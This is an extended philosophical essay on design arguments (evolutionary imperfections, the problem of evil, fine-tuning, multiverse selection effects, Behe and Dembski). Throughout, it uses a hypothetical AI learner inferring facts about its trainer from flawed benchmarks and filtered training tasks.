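The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a clearer case because it involves waste. It connects the brain to the voice box, but on the left side it runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and climbs back up. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route to the gills, passing behind an artery. As the descendants of fish evolved necks and their hearts moved further from their heads, the artery held the nerve down. Each extra millimetre was only a slight disadvantage, whereas a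 direct route would have required the embryo to arrange its nerves and arteries differently.

Defenders of design reply that the nerve also sends branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way. That may explain the branches, but not why the fibres for the voice box have to go with them. In fewer than one person in a hundred, an unusual artery lets the nerve on the right take the short route, and these people can usually speak normally.

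Common descent predicts the specific detour taken by the recurrent laryngeal nerve, not just that animals will have flaws. The detour should occur in both mice and giraffes, pass around the same artery and lengthen with the neck, and it does. We would expect a clumsy designer to make mistakes, but not the same one in thousands of species. Inheritance also explains why good solutions stay in the lineages where they arose. The human retina has blood vessels across its front and a blind spot, while the octopus retina is supplied from behind and has no blind spot. Vertebrates could not inherit the octopus's arrangement, but a designer of both could have copied it.

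Sober mentioned the octopus too, according to the student newspaper The Daily Cardinal (*Does intelligent design theory prove or disprove existence of God*, 2004). But he rejected Gould's argument along with Paley's. If God had the goals that Gould gives him, the panda's thumb is evidence against design, Sober said, "but why should we assume this?" Gould, like Paley, needs auxiliary assumptions about the designer. Perhaps God values variety, or likes making new things from old parts.

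This is a good objection to Gould's remark about a sensible God, but it doesn't challenge his account of the thumb's history. We would also expect makeshift thumbs and roundabout nerves from a designer who always worked by adjusting earlier models, as car makers often do. So these flaws are strong evidence that older structures changed in small steps, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone directed the changes.

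### Pain, pleasure and indifference

Philo never quite explains why the usefulness of pain should favour indifference. The philosopher Paul Draper offers an explanation in *Pain and Pleasure* (1989), which compares two hypotheses. Theism holds that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good person created the universe. The hypothesis of indifference holds that neither the nature nor the condition of living things on Earth results from kind or malicious acts by any nonhuman person. Indifference therefore allows for a designer, but only one who didn't care how animals would feel.

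His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most parts of an animal, such as its heart and teeth, help it to survive and reproduce.
2. If indifference is true, we should expect the capacity for pain and pleasure to work like any other part. It should usually be useful, as when fire hurts and food pleases, and sometimes misfire, as when a dying animal suffers to no purpose.
3. If theism is true, pain and pleasure differ from teeth, because pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good. God would need a moral reason to allow pain, and we have no reason to expect that moral reasons would match biological usefulness.
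4. So the facts about pain and pleasure are much more probable given indifference than given theism.

Draper divides these facts into three groups: useful pain and pleasure in beings capable of moral choice, useful pain and pleasure in other animals, and pain and pleasure with no known use. The probability of all the facts is the product of the probability of each group given the groups before it, so small advantages in each group multiply. If indifference makes each group three times as probable as theism does, the overall likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1.

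A theodicy, which is an explanation of why a good God would allow evil, can reduce this ratio. Let O be the facts about pain and pleasure, T theism, and R the claim that God has some particular reason for allowing pain, such as to let people develop courage. Then

P(O | T) = P(R | T) × P(O | T and R) + P(not R | T) × P(O | T and not R)

Suppose, using invented figures, that O has a probability of 0.27 given indifference and 0.01 given theism without the reason. Suppose also that adding the reason to theism would raise the probability of O to 0.27, but that the reason has a probability of only 0.1 given theism. Then P(O | T) is 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.036, and the ratio in favor of indifference falls from 27 to 7.5. A theodicy must both explain the suffering and be probable given theism to remove the advantage of indifference. Even a large remaining ratio need not settle the matter,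 because theism might have a higher prior probability or other evidence in its favor.

### Reasons we could not expect to see

Sceptical theists reject the third step because they think we can't judge what God would have reason to allow. Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, quotes an early statement of this view by the philosopher Stephen Wykstra, who argued that the goods for which God allows suffering should "very often be beyond our ken". Failing to see something is good evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably see it if it were. We can look into a garden and conclude that it contains no elephant, but not that it contains no fleas. If God's reasons are as hard for us to detect as the fleas, our failure to find them is very weak evidence that they don't exist.

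Draper anticipated the reply that God might have unknown reasons for allowing pain. God might also have unknown reasons for preventing it, and the two cancel out unless we have grounds to expect more of one kind than the other. The sceptical reply also undermines evidence for God's goodness. If we can't say what a good God would do, we can't treat health, friendship or fine weather as signs of goodness. Philo had already argued that unknown reasons might save a belief in God's goodness but could never establish it.

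In *A New Problem of Evil*, Stephen Law shows that the usual defences of a good god could also be used to defend an evil one: a creator who knows everything, can do anything and is utterly malicious. Most people dismiss this idea because the world contains too much good, such as love and laughter. But believers in an evil god could reply that he gives us free will because real wickedness requires it, even though some of us use it to be kind. They could say that regular laws of nature let murderers plan, though they also produce rainbows, and that we have children to love so that we will suffer more when they die. If some good thing still seemed pointless from the evil god's point of view, they could say that the reason for it may be beyond our understanding. Law asks why belief in a good god should be much more reasonable than this, and doubts that anyone can answer.

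Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, replies that Law relies on the good in the world to show that belief in an evil god is unreasonable, and that this argument from good fails. This blocks Law's inference that belief in a good god is unreasonable too, but it also means that a sceptical theist needs other grounds to rule out the evil god. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge*, extends the parody to further theodicies. *Skeptical Demonism* connects the dispute to Philo's list by testing both perfect goodness and perfect malice against indifference.

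A theist could try to break the symmetry by arguing that a good designer has a higher prior probability than a malicious one. Swinburne's God has no non-rational desires. If seeing that something is good is itself a reason to do it, then such a God's goodness needs no extra assumption, while malice does. But this argument depends on a disputed view about reasons, and the observed mixture of good and ill gives that view no support.

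The example learner has better grounds than most people for expecting hidden reasons. Its trainer might give a molecule a low score, even though it fits the protein perfectly, because it would damage a patient's liver, and the learner has never heard of livers or patients. So it shouldn't conclude that every strange score is a mistake. But for the same reason, it wouldn't be able to tell if its trainer wanted a poison.

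### Low reward and suffering

Draper's argument depends on pain being bad, and a low reward isn't the learner's equivalent of pain. In the simplest methods of training by reward, adding 10 to every score leaves the average adjustment to the weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. If low scores hurt and high ones didn't, the addition would remove the pain without changing what the learner learned, and it seems strange for pain to depend on a number that makes no difference to learning.

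Other behaviour may be more relevant. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Driven* quotes Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a case in which a model computed the right answer to a problem, gave a memorised wrong one instead and wrote that a demon had possessed it. Claude said that this could be a sophisticated pattern of language or a real welfare concern, and that it didn't know which. Anthropic's documentation for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists this "answer thrashing" among observations potentially relevant to welfare. Whatever the behaviour means, the evidence is the conflict between the two answers, and a model can score low without any such conflict.

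Rewards are also poor evidence of whether a trainer is kind. They show what the trainer wants done, much as Philo thought the machinery of animals served survival and not happiness. A trainer could reward molecules that fit whether or not they cared about the example learner.

### How common are mistakes?

Flaws in data and tests give a learner more evidence about its trainer. A label is the answer that a dataset records as correct, such as "tiger" for a photograph of a tiger. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program used a trained model's predictions to flag doubtful labels. Five people then reviewed each flagged example selected for checking, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.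 On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for the ImageNet photographs and about 10% for a set of quick drawings.

Test sets with careful human checking generally had fewer errors than those that relied on automatic collection, so an error rate gives some information about how a trainer works. But a learner may not notice the errors. Most were systematic, and larger models reproduced them more closely than smaller ones, scoring higher against the original labels and lower against the corrected ones. Training sets labelled by the same process would probably contain similar errors.

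SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug in open-source software. A model proposes a repair without seeing the tests that will grade it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the problem description. Since OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, the rate for the whole set may be much lower, but the 82 flawed problems found in the audit are already 16% of the set.

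Three experts had approved every problem in the set two years earlier. A learner that found this many broken tests might infer that its trainer was careless, when the trainer had taken a lot of care over something hard to check.

Some of the flaws resemble the panda's thumb. One test rejected any repair that did not include a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem. Nobody writing a new test would require that name. The original programmers had written the test to check their own repair, which contained the function, and the benchmark inherited it. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found the same kind of fault in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken.

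A solver that knows the history can sometimes solve a problem despite these faults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. On one of them, it used the software's release notes in its reasoning to guess an option that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't specify.

### People or a pipeline?

A learner has to assume something about what the trainer wanted before it can call a score wrong, so Sober's objection to Gould applies here too. Contradictions between scores are easier to judge. If the same molecule scores 0.9 for a protein on one day and 0.2 on another, no stable preference about molecules explains both scores. The learner can then infer, without knowing the purpose of the scoring, that it is noisy or has changed.

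It is harder to tell whether people made a mistake or an automatic pipeline did, meaning a chain of programs that collects and scores tasks with nobody looking at each one:

| Flaw | How people could cause it | How a pipeline could cause it | What might distinguish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Confusing a tiger with a cheetah | Searching for "crane" and mixing birds with machinery | Whether the confused things look alike |
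| Unsolvable task | Testing whether the learner admits defeat | Cutting a file short | Whether "no solution" earns a reward |
| Duplicate | Reusing old work to meet a deadline | Collecting one file twice | Whether the copies are exact or reworded |
| Correct answer rejected | Wanting something unstated | Reusing a test from another job | Whether the hidden requirement recurs in new puzzles |

Flaws can also suggest several trainers. Suppose that half of the example learner's puzzles give distances in one unit and half in another, and that the twelve puzzles with a missing atom all use the second unit. If one source made all the puzzles and its errors were unrelated to the unit, the probability that all twelve would use the second unit is (1/2)^12, or 1 in 4,096. If two teams each used their own unit and only one was careless, the probability is 1/2, since either team could have been the careless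 one. The pattern is therefore 2,048 times as probable with two such teams as with one source.

But a single program that dropped an atom whenever it converted one of the units would have left the same pattern. If the fault was equally likely to be in either conversion, the probability is again 1/2, so the twelve puzzles can't distinguish a careless team from a faulty program. The learner would have to look at which atoms are missing. A program would probably drop atoms by some rule, such as always dropping the last one in the list, whereas people would be more likely to drop different ones.

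Signs of haste are similar. If mistakes become more frequent towards the end of each batch and drop when the next one starts, tired people or a deadline would explain the pattern better than a program that treats every puzzle alike.

Repairs may reveal more than the original faults. Philo's dead god would never fix anything, so if broken puzzles stop appearing, something is probably still maintaining the supply. It could be a simple filter that removes any puzzle with very low scores, but that would also remove sound, difficult puzzles. If only the broken ones disappear, whatever removes them can distinguish broken puzzles from difficult ones. It needn't be a person, since OpenAI had AI agents do much of this sorting in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the human engineers identified 249.

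## Does fine-tuning need explaining if observers could see nothing else?

If someone removed every broken puzzle before the example learner saw it, the learner would find only sound ones, however many had been broken. The learner would be wrong to conclude that the people who wrote the puzzles rarely made mistakes. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect, because the observer could have seen only some of the possible results. Most of their debate about it concerns a modern design argument that starts from physics, where natural selection offers no rival explanation.

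Physical theories contain constants whose values physicists have to measure because the theories don't determine them. Many physicists think life could exist only if several of these constants fell within narrow ranges. They call the universe fine-tuned for life, without implying that anyone tuned it.

### How far could the constants vary?

The strong nuclear force holds atomic nuclei together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, if this force had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. If it had been weaker by a similar amount, stars would have made few elements heavier than hydrogen. Life as we know it also needs carbon and oxygen, which sets a much tighter limit of 0.4% in either direction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on design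 arguments.

The cosmological constant measures the energy of empty space. Current theories lead physicists to expect a value at least 10^50 times the real one, and on some assumptions 10^123 times. But galaxies could form only if the value were no more than a few powers of ten above the real one. The philosopher Robin Collins gives a limit that seems much stricter, one part in 10^53, but the two figures are compatible if his is a fraction of the range that theory suggests rather than of the actual value.

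The weak nuclear force is one reason such figures should be treated with care. If it had been about ten times weaker, the early universe would have turned its hydrogen into helium, leaving no long-lived stars like the sun. But a universe with no weak force at all might support life if the other forces had suitable strengths.

The physicist Victor Stenger objected that most fine-tuning calculations change one constant and hold the rest fixed. Luke Barnes, an astrophysicist, replied with a review of studies that change several at once, and concluded that the range of values that permits life is probably still very small. Fred Adams, another astrophysicist, thinks the range is considerable, and that a slightly stronger strong force and slightly weaker gravity might have given life more opportunities. If Adams is right, a designer who wanted as much life as possible could have chosen better values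 for the constants.

Physics may also explain some of the coincidences. The density of the early universe had to be extremely close to a critical value, or the universe would have collapsed or thinned out before stars could form. According to the theory of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion would have brought the density close to that value from many different starting points. Darwin gave the same kind of explanation for eyes. But it is harder to imagine a mechanism that would produce most of the other constants, because they form no clear pattern, whereas the critical density already has a special role in physics.

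### Luck or a designer

Let R be the fact that the constants are right for life, and D the hypothesis that a designer chose them. Observing R multiplies the odds in favour of D by the likelihood ratio, P(R | D) / P(R | not D).

Swinburne and Collins both defend arguments of this form. They hold that P(R | not D) is tiny, because chance would almost always give values outside the life-permitting range. Swinburne adds that P(R | D) is not tiny, because the God of traditional theism would quite probably make an orderly world with a place for beings like us. Sober doubts that we can judge what a cosmic designer would do, just as he doubted it of Paley's designer of eyes. The philosopher Michael Rota replies that even a P(R | D) of one in a billion would be enough. If P(R | not D) were 1 in 10^53, the evidence would still favour a designer by 10^44 to 1.

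Some philosophers deny that there is anything to explain. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^100, and nobody looks for a special cause of the one that turned up. The philosopher John Leslie accepts the point about coins, but thinks we should not dismiss an improbable result when a reasonable explanation is available. Bayes' rule supports Leslie, because the strength of the evidence for D depends on the ratio of P(R | D) to P(R | not D), so a small P(R | not D) is not enough.

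It is less clear that P(R | not D) has a value at all. Lydia McGrew, who defended likelihood arguments for design against Sober, raised this difficulty in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2001), a paper she wrote with Timothy McGrew and Eric Vestrup. If a constant could have been any positive number and we have no reason to favour some values over others, ranges of equal width should be equally probable. But there are infinitely many ranges of width 1. If each has the same probability above zero, the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero. The total must be 1, so no distribution can give all the ranges the same probability.

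We could drop the requirement that the probabilities of the small ranges add up to the probability of the whole, and say that every finite range has probability zero. But a range a billion times wider would then also have probability zero, so a universe that needed hardly any tuning would be equally strong evidence for a designer. The philosopher Jeffrey Koperski thinks defenders of the argument could accept this result, but most people would find it very odd.

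Collins avoids the problem by counting only those values for which physicists can work out whether life would be possible. That makes the range finite, but it also makes the answer depend on what physicists can calculate. The argument is stronger for the cosmological constant than for constants whose possible range is unknown, because physicists can estimate from theory how large the cosmological constant might have been.

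### The fishing net

In 1939 the English astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone who studies sea life with a net whose holes are two inches wide, and who concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Sober uses a similar example against the fine-tuning argument. Suppose you catch 50 fish in a lake, all more than ten inches long. One hypothesis is that every fish in the lake is that long, and another is that only half are. Your catch has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and about 1 in 10^15 under the second, so the first seems far better. Then you find that your net cannot hold anything shorter than ten inches. A catch of long fish now has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it gives you no reason to prefer either one.

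Sober thinks our existence works like the net. We could not have observed constants that rule out observers, so we should take this into account when comparing the two hypotheses. He writes the selection effect as "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right". Given this, the constants are certain to be right whether or not there is a designer. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the argument fails however wide or narrow the life-permitting range is.

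### The firing squad

In *Universes* (1989), Leslie answers with a story about a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner plainly has evidence that they meant to miss. If there were twelve marksmen and each missed by accident once in 100 shots, the probability that all twelve would miss by accident would be 1 in 10^24. Yet Sober's reasoning implies that the prisoner has no such evidence, because he would not be alive to notice if they had hit him.

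In 2005 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that Sober had misstated the selection effect. The effect is only that *if* we exist, the constants must be right. Sober also assumed that we do exist, which makes the right constants certain in advance. Without that assumption, a designer can still make the right constants more probable than chance does. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen proposed treating information about how we came to observe something as part of the evidence rather than as something we already knew.

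Both proposals explain why the net and the firing squad lead to different answers. Someone who keeps fishing will eventually have 50 long fish whether half the lake's fish are long or all of them are. The net determines which fish turn up, but a catch is almost equally likely under either hypothesis, whereas the prisoner's chance of being alive to observe anything differs enormously between his two hypotheses.

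Sober kept his objection in a 2009 reply and distinguished the cases by the order of events. The prisoner was alive before the shots, when he might or might not have survived them, so he learns something when he finds himself alive, whereas nobody was alive before the constants had their values. But this difference seems too slight to matter. Suppose you learn that a clinic would have discarded the embryo you grew from unless a machine happened to produce one particular twelve-digit number, and that a technician could have tampered with the machine. You could not have wondered about the number beforehand, but you would still be right to suspect the technician.

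### What do we already know?

Much of the disagreement is about which facts to count as background knowledge, meaning what we take for granted before we consider the evidence:

| Background knowledge | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| We exist | The constants are right for life | No support for a designer, since the evidence was certain either way |
| Neither our existence nor the values of the constants | The constants are right for life | Support for a designer, if chance would rarely produce such constants |
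| Life exists | Life requires constants in narrow ranges | Depends on which laws a designer would choose |

Collins takes the second option, and so does Bradley Monton, a philosopher who criticises the fine-tuning argument. This option requires us to ask what a reasoner would believe if they didn't yet know that the universe permits life. Monton points out that such a reasoner couldn't know that they exist, at least as a living thing. They also couldn't use scripture to support their prior probability that God exists, because scripture implies that there is life.

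The philosophers Roger White and John Roberts have explored the third option, which fits the history better because people always knew that there was life, and physicists later discovered that it depends on constants falling within narrow ranges. Suppose that the laws of nature could have been strict, so that one combination of constants in 1,000 permits life, or lax, so that half do. Suppose also that the two kinds of law were equally probable without a designer. Given that life exists, the probability of strict laws without a designer is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5), or 1 in 501. If a designer would be equally likely to choose either kind of law, and would then choose constants that permit life, the probability of strict laws is 1/2. Discovering that the laws are strict would then favour a designer by about 250 to 1.

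Weisberg objected in 2012 that a designer who wants life has no obvious reason to choose in that order. If the designer instead picks at random from all the life-permitting combinations, and each kind of law has the same total number of combinations, then only 1 in 501 of the life-permitting combinations has strict laws. The probability of strict laws is then the same with or without a designer, so the discovery favours neither. The answer again depends on an assumption about the designer that we have no good way to check.

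### Many universes

Another explanation of fine-tuning is a multiverse, a collection of many universes with different constants. If each of n universes independently has probability p of being suitable for life, the probability that at least one is suitable is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and there are ten million universes, this is about 99.995%. Any observers will be in a suitable universe, so they should not be surprised to find suitable constants.

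Some physicists have reasons besides fine-tuning to believe in a multiverse. In many versions of inflation, new regions of space keep forming forever, and string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces, allows a vast number of different sets of constants. But the multiverse idea is very hard to test, because to predict what a typical observer should see, physicists have to compare infinite numbers of observers, and they have not agreed on how to do it.

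In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that some inferences to many universes commit what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. The conclusion does not follow, because earlier rolls don't make this roll more likely to be a double six. White extended the objection to universes that exist side by side. More universes make it more probable that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. White argued that when we know a specific fact, we can't reason from a vaguer one instead. If I feel sick, then someone in the room feels sick, which would have been more probable if Adam had got drunk. But because I know that the sick person is me, my sickness is no evidence that Adam got drunk.

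P. J. McGrath replied that the gambler could have walked in on any roll, but we could not have found ourselves in a lifeless universe. We are more like someone who waits outside until a double six comes up and the staff call them in. That person would be right to suspect there had been many rolls. White answered that we were not disembodied spirits waiting for any suitable universe to appear.

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, tried to get beyond this exchange of analogies. They took three leading rules for reasoning from evidence about oneself, and applied each to an invented choice between one universe and four. Each universe is a single room in one of four equally probable colours and holds at most one observer. You find yourself in a black room. The last two columns give the factor by which this favours four universes over one:

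| Rule | How to weight each possible world | If every universe has an observer | If each has a one in ten chance of an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised conditionalisation | Count it fully if anyone in it has your evidence | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Self-indication | By the number of observers with your evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Self-sampling | By the share of its observers who have your evidence | 1 | 3.44 |

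The self-sampling figure of 3.44 is the chance that anyone exists at all with four universes, which is 1 − 0.9^4 or about 0.344, divided by the same chance with one universe, which is 0.1. The share of observers in black rooms is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

All three rules support the larger number of universes, contrary to what Hacking and White argued. But with self-indication the factor is 4 whether or not life is rare, so fine-tuning adds no support. White had already noticed that an argument of this kind would not depend on fine-tuning.

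Each rule also has strange consequences. Under the first two, reading almost any long book is evidence for a huge multiverse, because somebody is more likely to read exactly those words if there are more universes. Self-sampling avoids this but favours theories with fewer observers in total. It can therefore raise the probability that a doomsday device will destroy humanity from one in a million to near certainty, because an early end would mean far fewer people.

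Isaacs and colleagues therefore proved a more general result, which the case of two universes illustrates. If each universe has a one in ten chance of life, the probability that exactly one is inhabited is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 with two universes, and 0.1 with one. If our evidence comes only from inside our own universe, we cannot tell from it whether an empty one also exists. So any rule that meets a few modest conditions must favour two universes over one by at least 1.8 to 1.

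The proof assumes that a universe has the same chance of life whether it is alone or one of many. Isaacs and colleagues point out that this would be false if God wanted at least one universe to contain life and did not care how many there were. A lone universe would then be certain to have life, while any given one of many might not. The result therefore lets us compare luck in one universe with luck in many, but not decide between a multiverse and a designer.

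Physicists have also argued over these rules since at least the 1990s. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) defends a rule, close to self-indication, that weights each possible universe in proportion to the number of observer-moments it contains in the relevant subjective state. It also argues against the charge that such rules rest on a fallacy about selection.

### What does this universe's existence add?

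Defenders of White have replied that we need to separate the fact that this universe exists from the fact that it is right for life. *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* does this with a story about two rooms. A coin toss decides whether each room exists, and each room that exists contains a sleeper. The sleeper then wakes only if a roll of two dice comes up double six. Jane wakes up and wonders whether there are two rooms.

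The probability of two rooms was initially 1/4. Learning that this room exists raises it to 1/2, because the other room's coin is still as likely to have landed heads as tails. The double six that woke Jane doesn't change the probability further, since her dice had no connection with the other room. Boyce (2025) argues in *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse* that the casino analogies have the same structure. When the staff call the gambler in, the fact that this roll happened is evidence of many rolls, and the improbability of a double six is irrelevant. Boyce and Swenson go further in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse*, arguing that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe.

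This reply depends on whether a universe's existence is independent of its constants. Jane's room exists whatever her dice show, but it is much less clear that this very universe would have existed with different constants. If it wouldn't have, its existence is not a separate fact that we can count first.

Other recent work disagrees with Boyce for different reasons. *Fine-tuning should make us more confident that other universes exist* defends the inference by distinguishing ideal from non-ideal evidential support. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, rejects White's objection but still doubts the inference, because it unfairly compares a multiverse theory that explains where the constants come from with the usual single-universe theory, which takes them as given. A fair rival would be a single-universe theory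 that also explained the constants, and there may be several that nobody has thought of. Paley's design argument had the same weakness before Darwin proposed natural selection as an alternative explanation.

### Two hundred solvable tasks

Suppose the example learner finds that it solved every task in a batch of 200. It has two advantages over the cosmologists. It existed before the tasks arrived, so it can ask how many it should have expected to be solvable without imagining that it doesn't exist. And the share of solvable tasks in a pool must lie between 0 and 1, so the objection about infinite ranges doesn't apply.

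If one task in ten in the pool was impossible and nobody removed any, the probability that all 200 would be solvable is 0.9^200, or about 1 in 1.4 billion. If the learner had no idea what the share was and treated every share as equally probable, the probability would be 1 in 201. But if something removed the impossible tasks first, the result was certain:

| Hypothesis | Probability that all 200 are solvable |
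|---|---|
| No filter, one task in ten impossible | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| No filter, every share of solvable tasks equally probable | 1 in 201 |
| Filter, one task in ten impossible | 1 |
| Filter, nine tasks in ten impossible | 1 |

The last two rows correspond to the fishing net. If there was a filter, the learner can't tell from the 200 tasks whether the pool was good or bad, so it can't infer that careful people wrote them. The timing might give it a clue, since a supplier would have to check about 2,000 tasks to find 200 good ones in the worse pool but only about 222 in the better one. The learner knows exactly which learner it is, so doubt about its own identity doesn't cause the problem. This fits Bradley's claim in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* that selection effects cause the trouble in such puzzles.

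But the learner doesn't know in advance that there was a filter, and its evidence strongly favours a filter over an unfiltered pool with many impossible tasks. What this implies about a trainer depends on the kind of filter.

Some trainers build filters on purpose. The Chinese AI company Z.ai describes one in *GLM-5.3*, its account of the model of that name. AI agents collect patterns from real work and turn them into training tasks, and a "judge agent" attempts each task to check that it is solvable. Other checks make sure that the scoring program gives no credit for doing nothing. The company says people still do a meaningful amount of this work.

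If a learner could establish that its tasks had passed through a filter like this, it could infer that someone cared whether they were solvable, probably because impossible tasks waste computing. It could also infer that something else was able to solve them. If it repeatedly failed tasks for weeks before mastering them, it could conclude that the judge was more capable than it was. But it would know nothing more about what the trainer wanted the molecules for.

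A filter can also arise unintentionally. In one common method of training by reward, the learner attempts each task several times. The training process then compares each attempt's score with the average for that task and adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference. Suppose one of eight attempts scores 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets +0.875, each of the others gets −0.125, and the weights change. If all eight attempts score 0, or all eight score 1, every difference is 0 and the task doesn't change the weights.

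A learner that had no record of its tasks, and could judge them only by what training had left in its weights, would therefore find no trace of the tasks it always failed. It could not tell whether it had met 1,000 impossible tasks or none. If it concluded that someone had kept impossible tasks out of its training, it would be making the same mistake as Eddington's fisherman. The trainer chose the scoring method but may not have considered whether the tasks were solvable.

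This accidental filter affects the weights but not the record, so the example learner can rule it out by checking that its record is complete. It would still have to consider earlier accidents. For example, the tasks might come from a database that lists only proteins for which chemists have already found a molecule that fits. Every task would then be solvable because of what chemists chose to publish, whether or not the trainer cared about solvability.

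A learner without a record can still look for impossible tasks with unreliable scoring. If a faulty program gives such a task 0.9 on one attempt and 0.2 on another, the task leaves a trace because the scores differ. A judge agent that found the task impossible would have removed it. So if faulty scoring is common but the learner finds no traces of such tasks, it has some evidence that somebody built a check.

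Trainers may also select whole learners. Suppose that each training run has a one in ten chance of drawing tasks good enough to produce a useful learner, and that the trainer deletes the other learners. A learner that is kept might wonder whether there were 20 runs or only one. If it can reason about this only after the trainer decides to keep it, it is like McGrath's gambler. The chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.88, compared with 0.1 for a single run, so self-sampling favours 20 runs by nearly 9 to 1. But if every learner can reason from the start, every run has an observer, and self-sampling does not favour 20 runs over one. A learner that remembers the start of its training is in this position, like the prisoner. Its success is still some evidence that somebody meant the training to work, by up to 10 to 1 over luck.

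## Is there a formal test for design?

The earlier calculations of how much ordered tasks support the existence of a trainer all needed an estimate of what a trainer would probably do. In the 1990s the intelligent design movement, a mostly American group arguing that some features of living things show design, tried to do without such estimates. Its members looked for a mark that no mindless process could leave, so that anyone who found it could infer a designer without knowing the designer's goals. The biochemist Michael Behe thought he had found such a mark in the machinery of cells, and the mathematician William Dembski tried to define one with a formula.

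### Mousetraps and motors

In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), Behe calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched parts that contribute to its basic function and it effectively stops working when any one of them is missing. His example is a mousetrap with a platform, a spring, a hammer, a catch and a bar that holds the hammer back. Without its spring, the trap catches no mice at all.

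His best-known biological example is the bacterial flagellum, a long filament that some bacteria spin like a propeller. Protons flowing into the cell turn a rotary motor, and a flexible hook connects the motor to the filament. A typical flagellum takes about 40 kinds of protein, and a bacterium that lacks any one of many of these can't swim. Behe's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection keeps a new part only if the part is useful when it appears.
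2. An irreducibly complex system can't do its job until all its parts are in place.
3. So selection could not have built the system one part at a time, and the parts are very unlikely to have come together all at once.
4. We know that minds can build such systems, so a mind is the best explanation.

Behe allowed that a system might evolve by an indirect route, but he thought this became less likely as the number of interacting parts grew.

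Biologists replied that indirect routes are common. Parts can change function, so an earlier version of a system may have done a different job before it could do its present one. The biologist Kenneth Miller illustrated this by removing the catch and holding bar from a mousetrap and wearing the rest as a tie clip.

A part can also start out as helpful and become necessary later. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this in 1918, long before Behe. When a new feature improves an organism, later features come to depend on it, until the organism can't live without it. For example, lungs helped some fish that also had gills. Their descendants on land lost the gills, and now die without lungs. Muller expected evolution to produce such interlocking systems. Removing a part shows what a system needs today, but not the order in which it acquired its parts.

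Jamie Bridgham, Sean Carroll and Joseph Thornton tested a small case in 2006. The hormone aldosterone helps control salt in the body by activating a particular receptor, so it is hard to see how either could have been useful before the other. The researchers compared receptors from living animals, inferred the sequence of an ancestral receptor more than 450 million years old, and made it in the laboratory. Aldosterone activated it, although the hormone evolved much later. Before then, the receptor had responded to older hormones of similar shape.

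Behe replied that one protein and its hormone were far too simple to count as irreducibly complex. That is fair under his definition, but the experiment does refute the more general idea that two things which now need each other must have arisen together.

Nobody has reconstructed the history of the flagellum in the same detail. But about ten of its proteins have close relatives in a syringe-like structure that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. In a 2006 review, Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke found that only two of the twenty or so proteins that every flagellum seemed to need had no known relatives elsewhere. Defenders of design reply that the syringe probably evolved from the flagellum. Even so, the syringe shows that many of the parts can do something useful together without the rest.

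Behe defended his argument in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), in which Pennsylvania parents sued a school board that wanted students to hear about intelligent design in biology lessons. Judge John E. Jones III found that scientists had refuted the claim about irreducible complexity, and ruled that intelligent design is not science. He added that irreducible complexity would be at most a test of evolution, not of design. This last point is one of logic, so it doesn't depend on a judge's authority in biology. Even if selection could not have made the flagellum, it would not follow that a designer did, unless we had ruled out every other explanation.

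### Law, chance or design

Dembski tried to supply that missing step. He announced in First Things' *Science and Design* that there was now a rigorous criterion for telling intelligently caused objects from others. His book *The Design Inference* (1998) presents it as a filter:

1. If the event was highly probable, attribute it to a law.
2. If not, attribute it to chance, unless it is both extremely improbable and "specified".
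3. If neither law nor chance will do, infer design.

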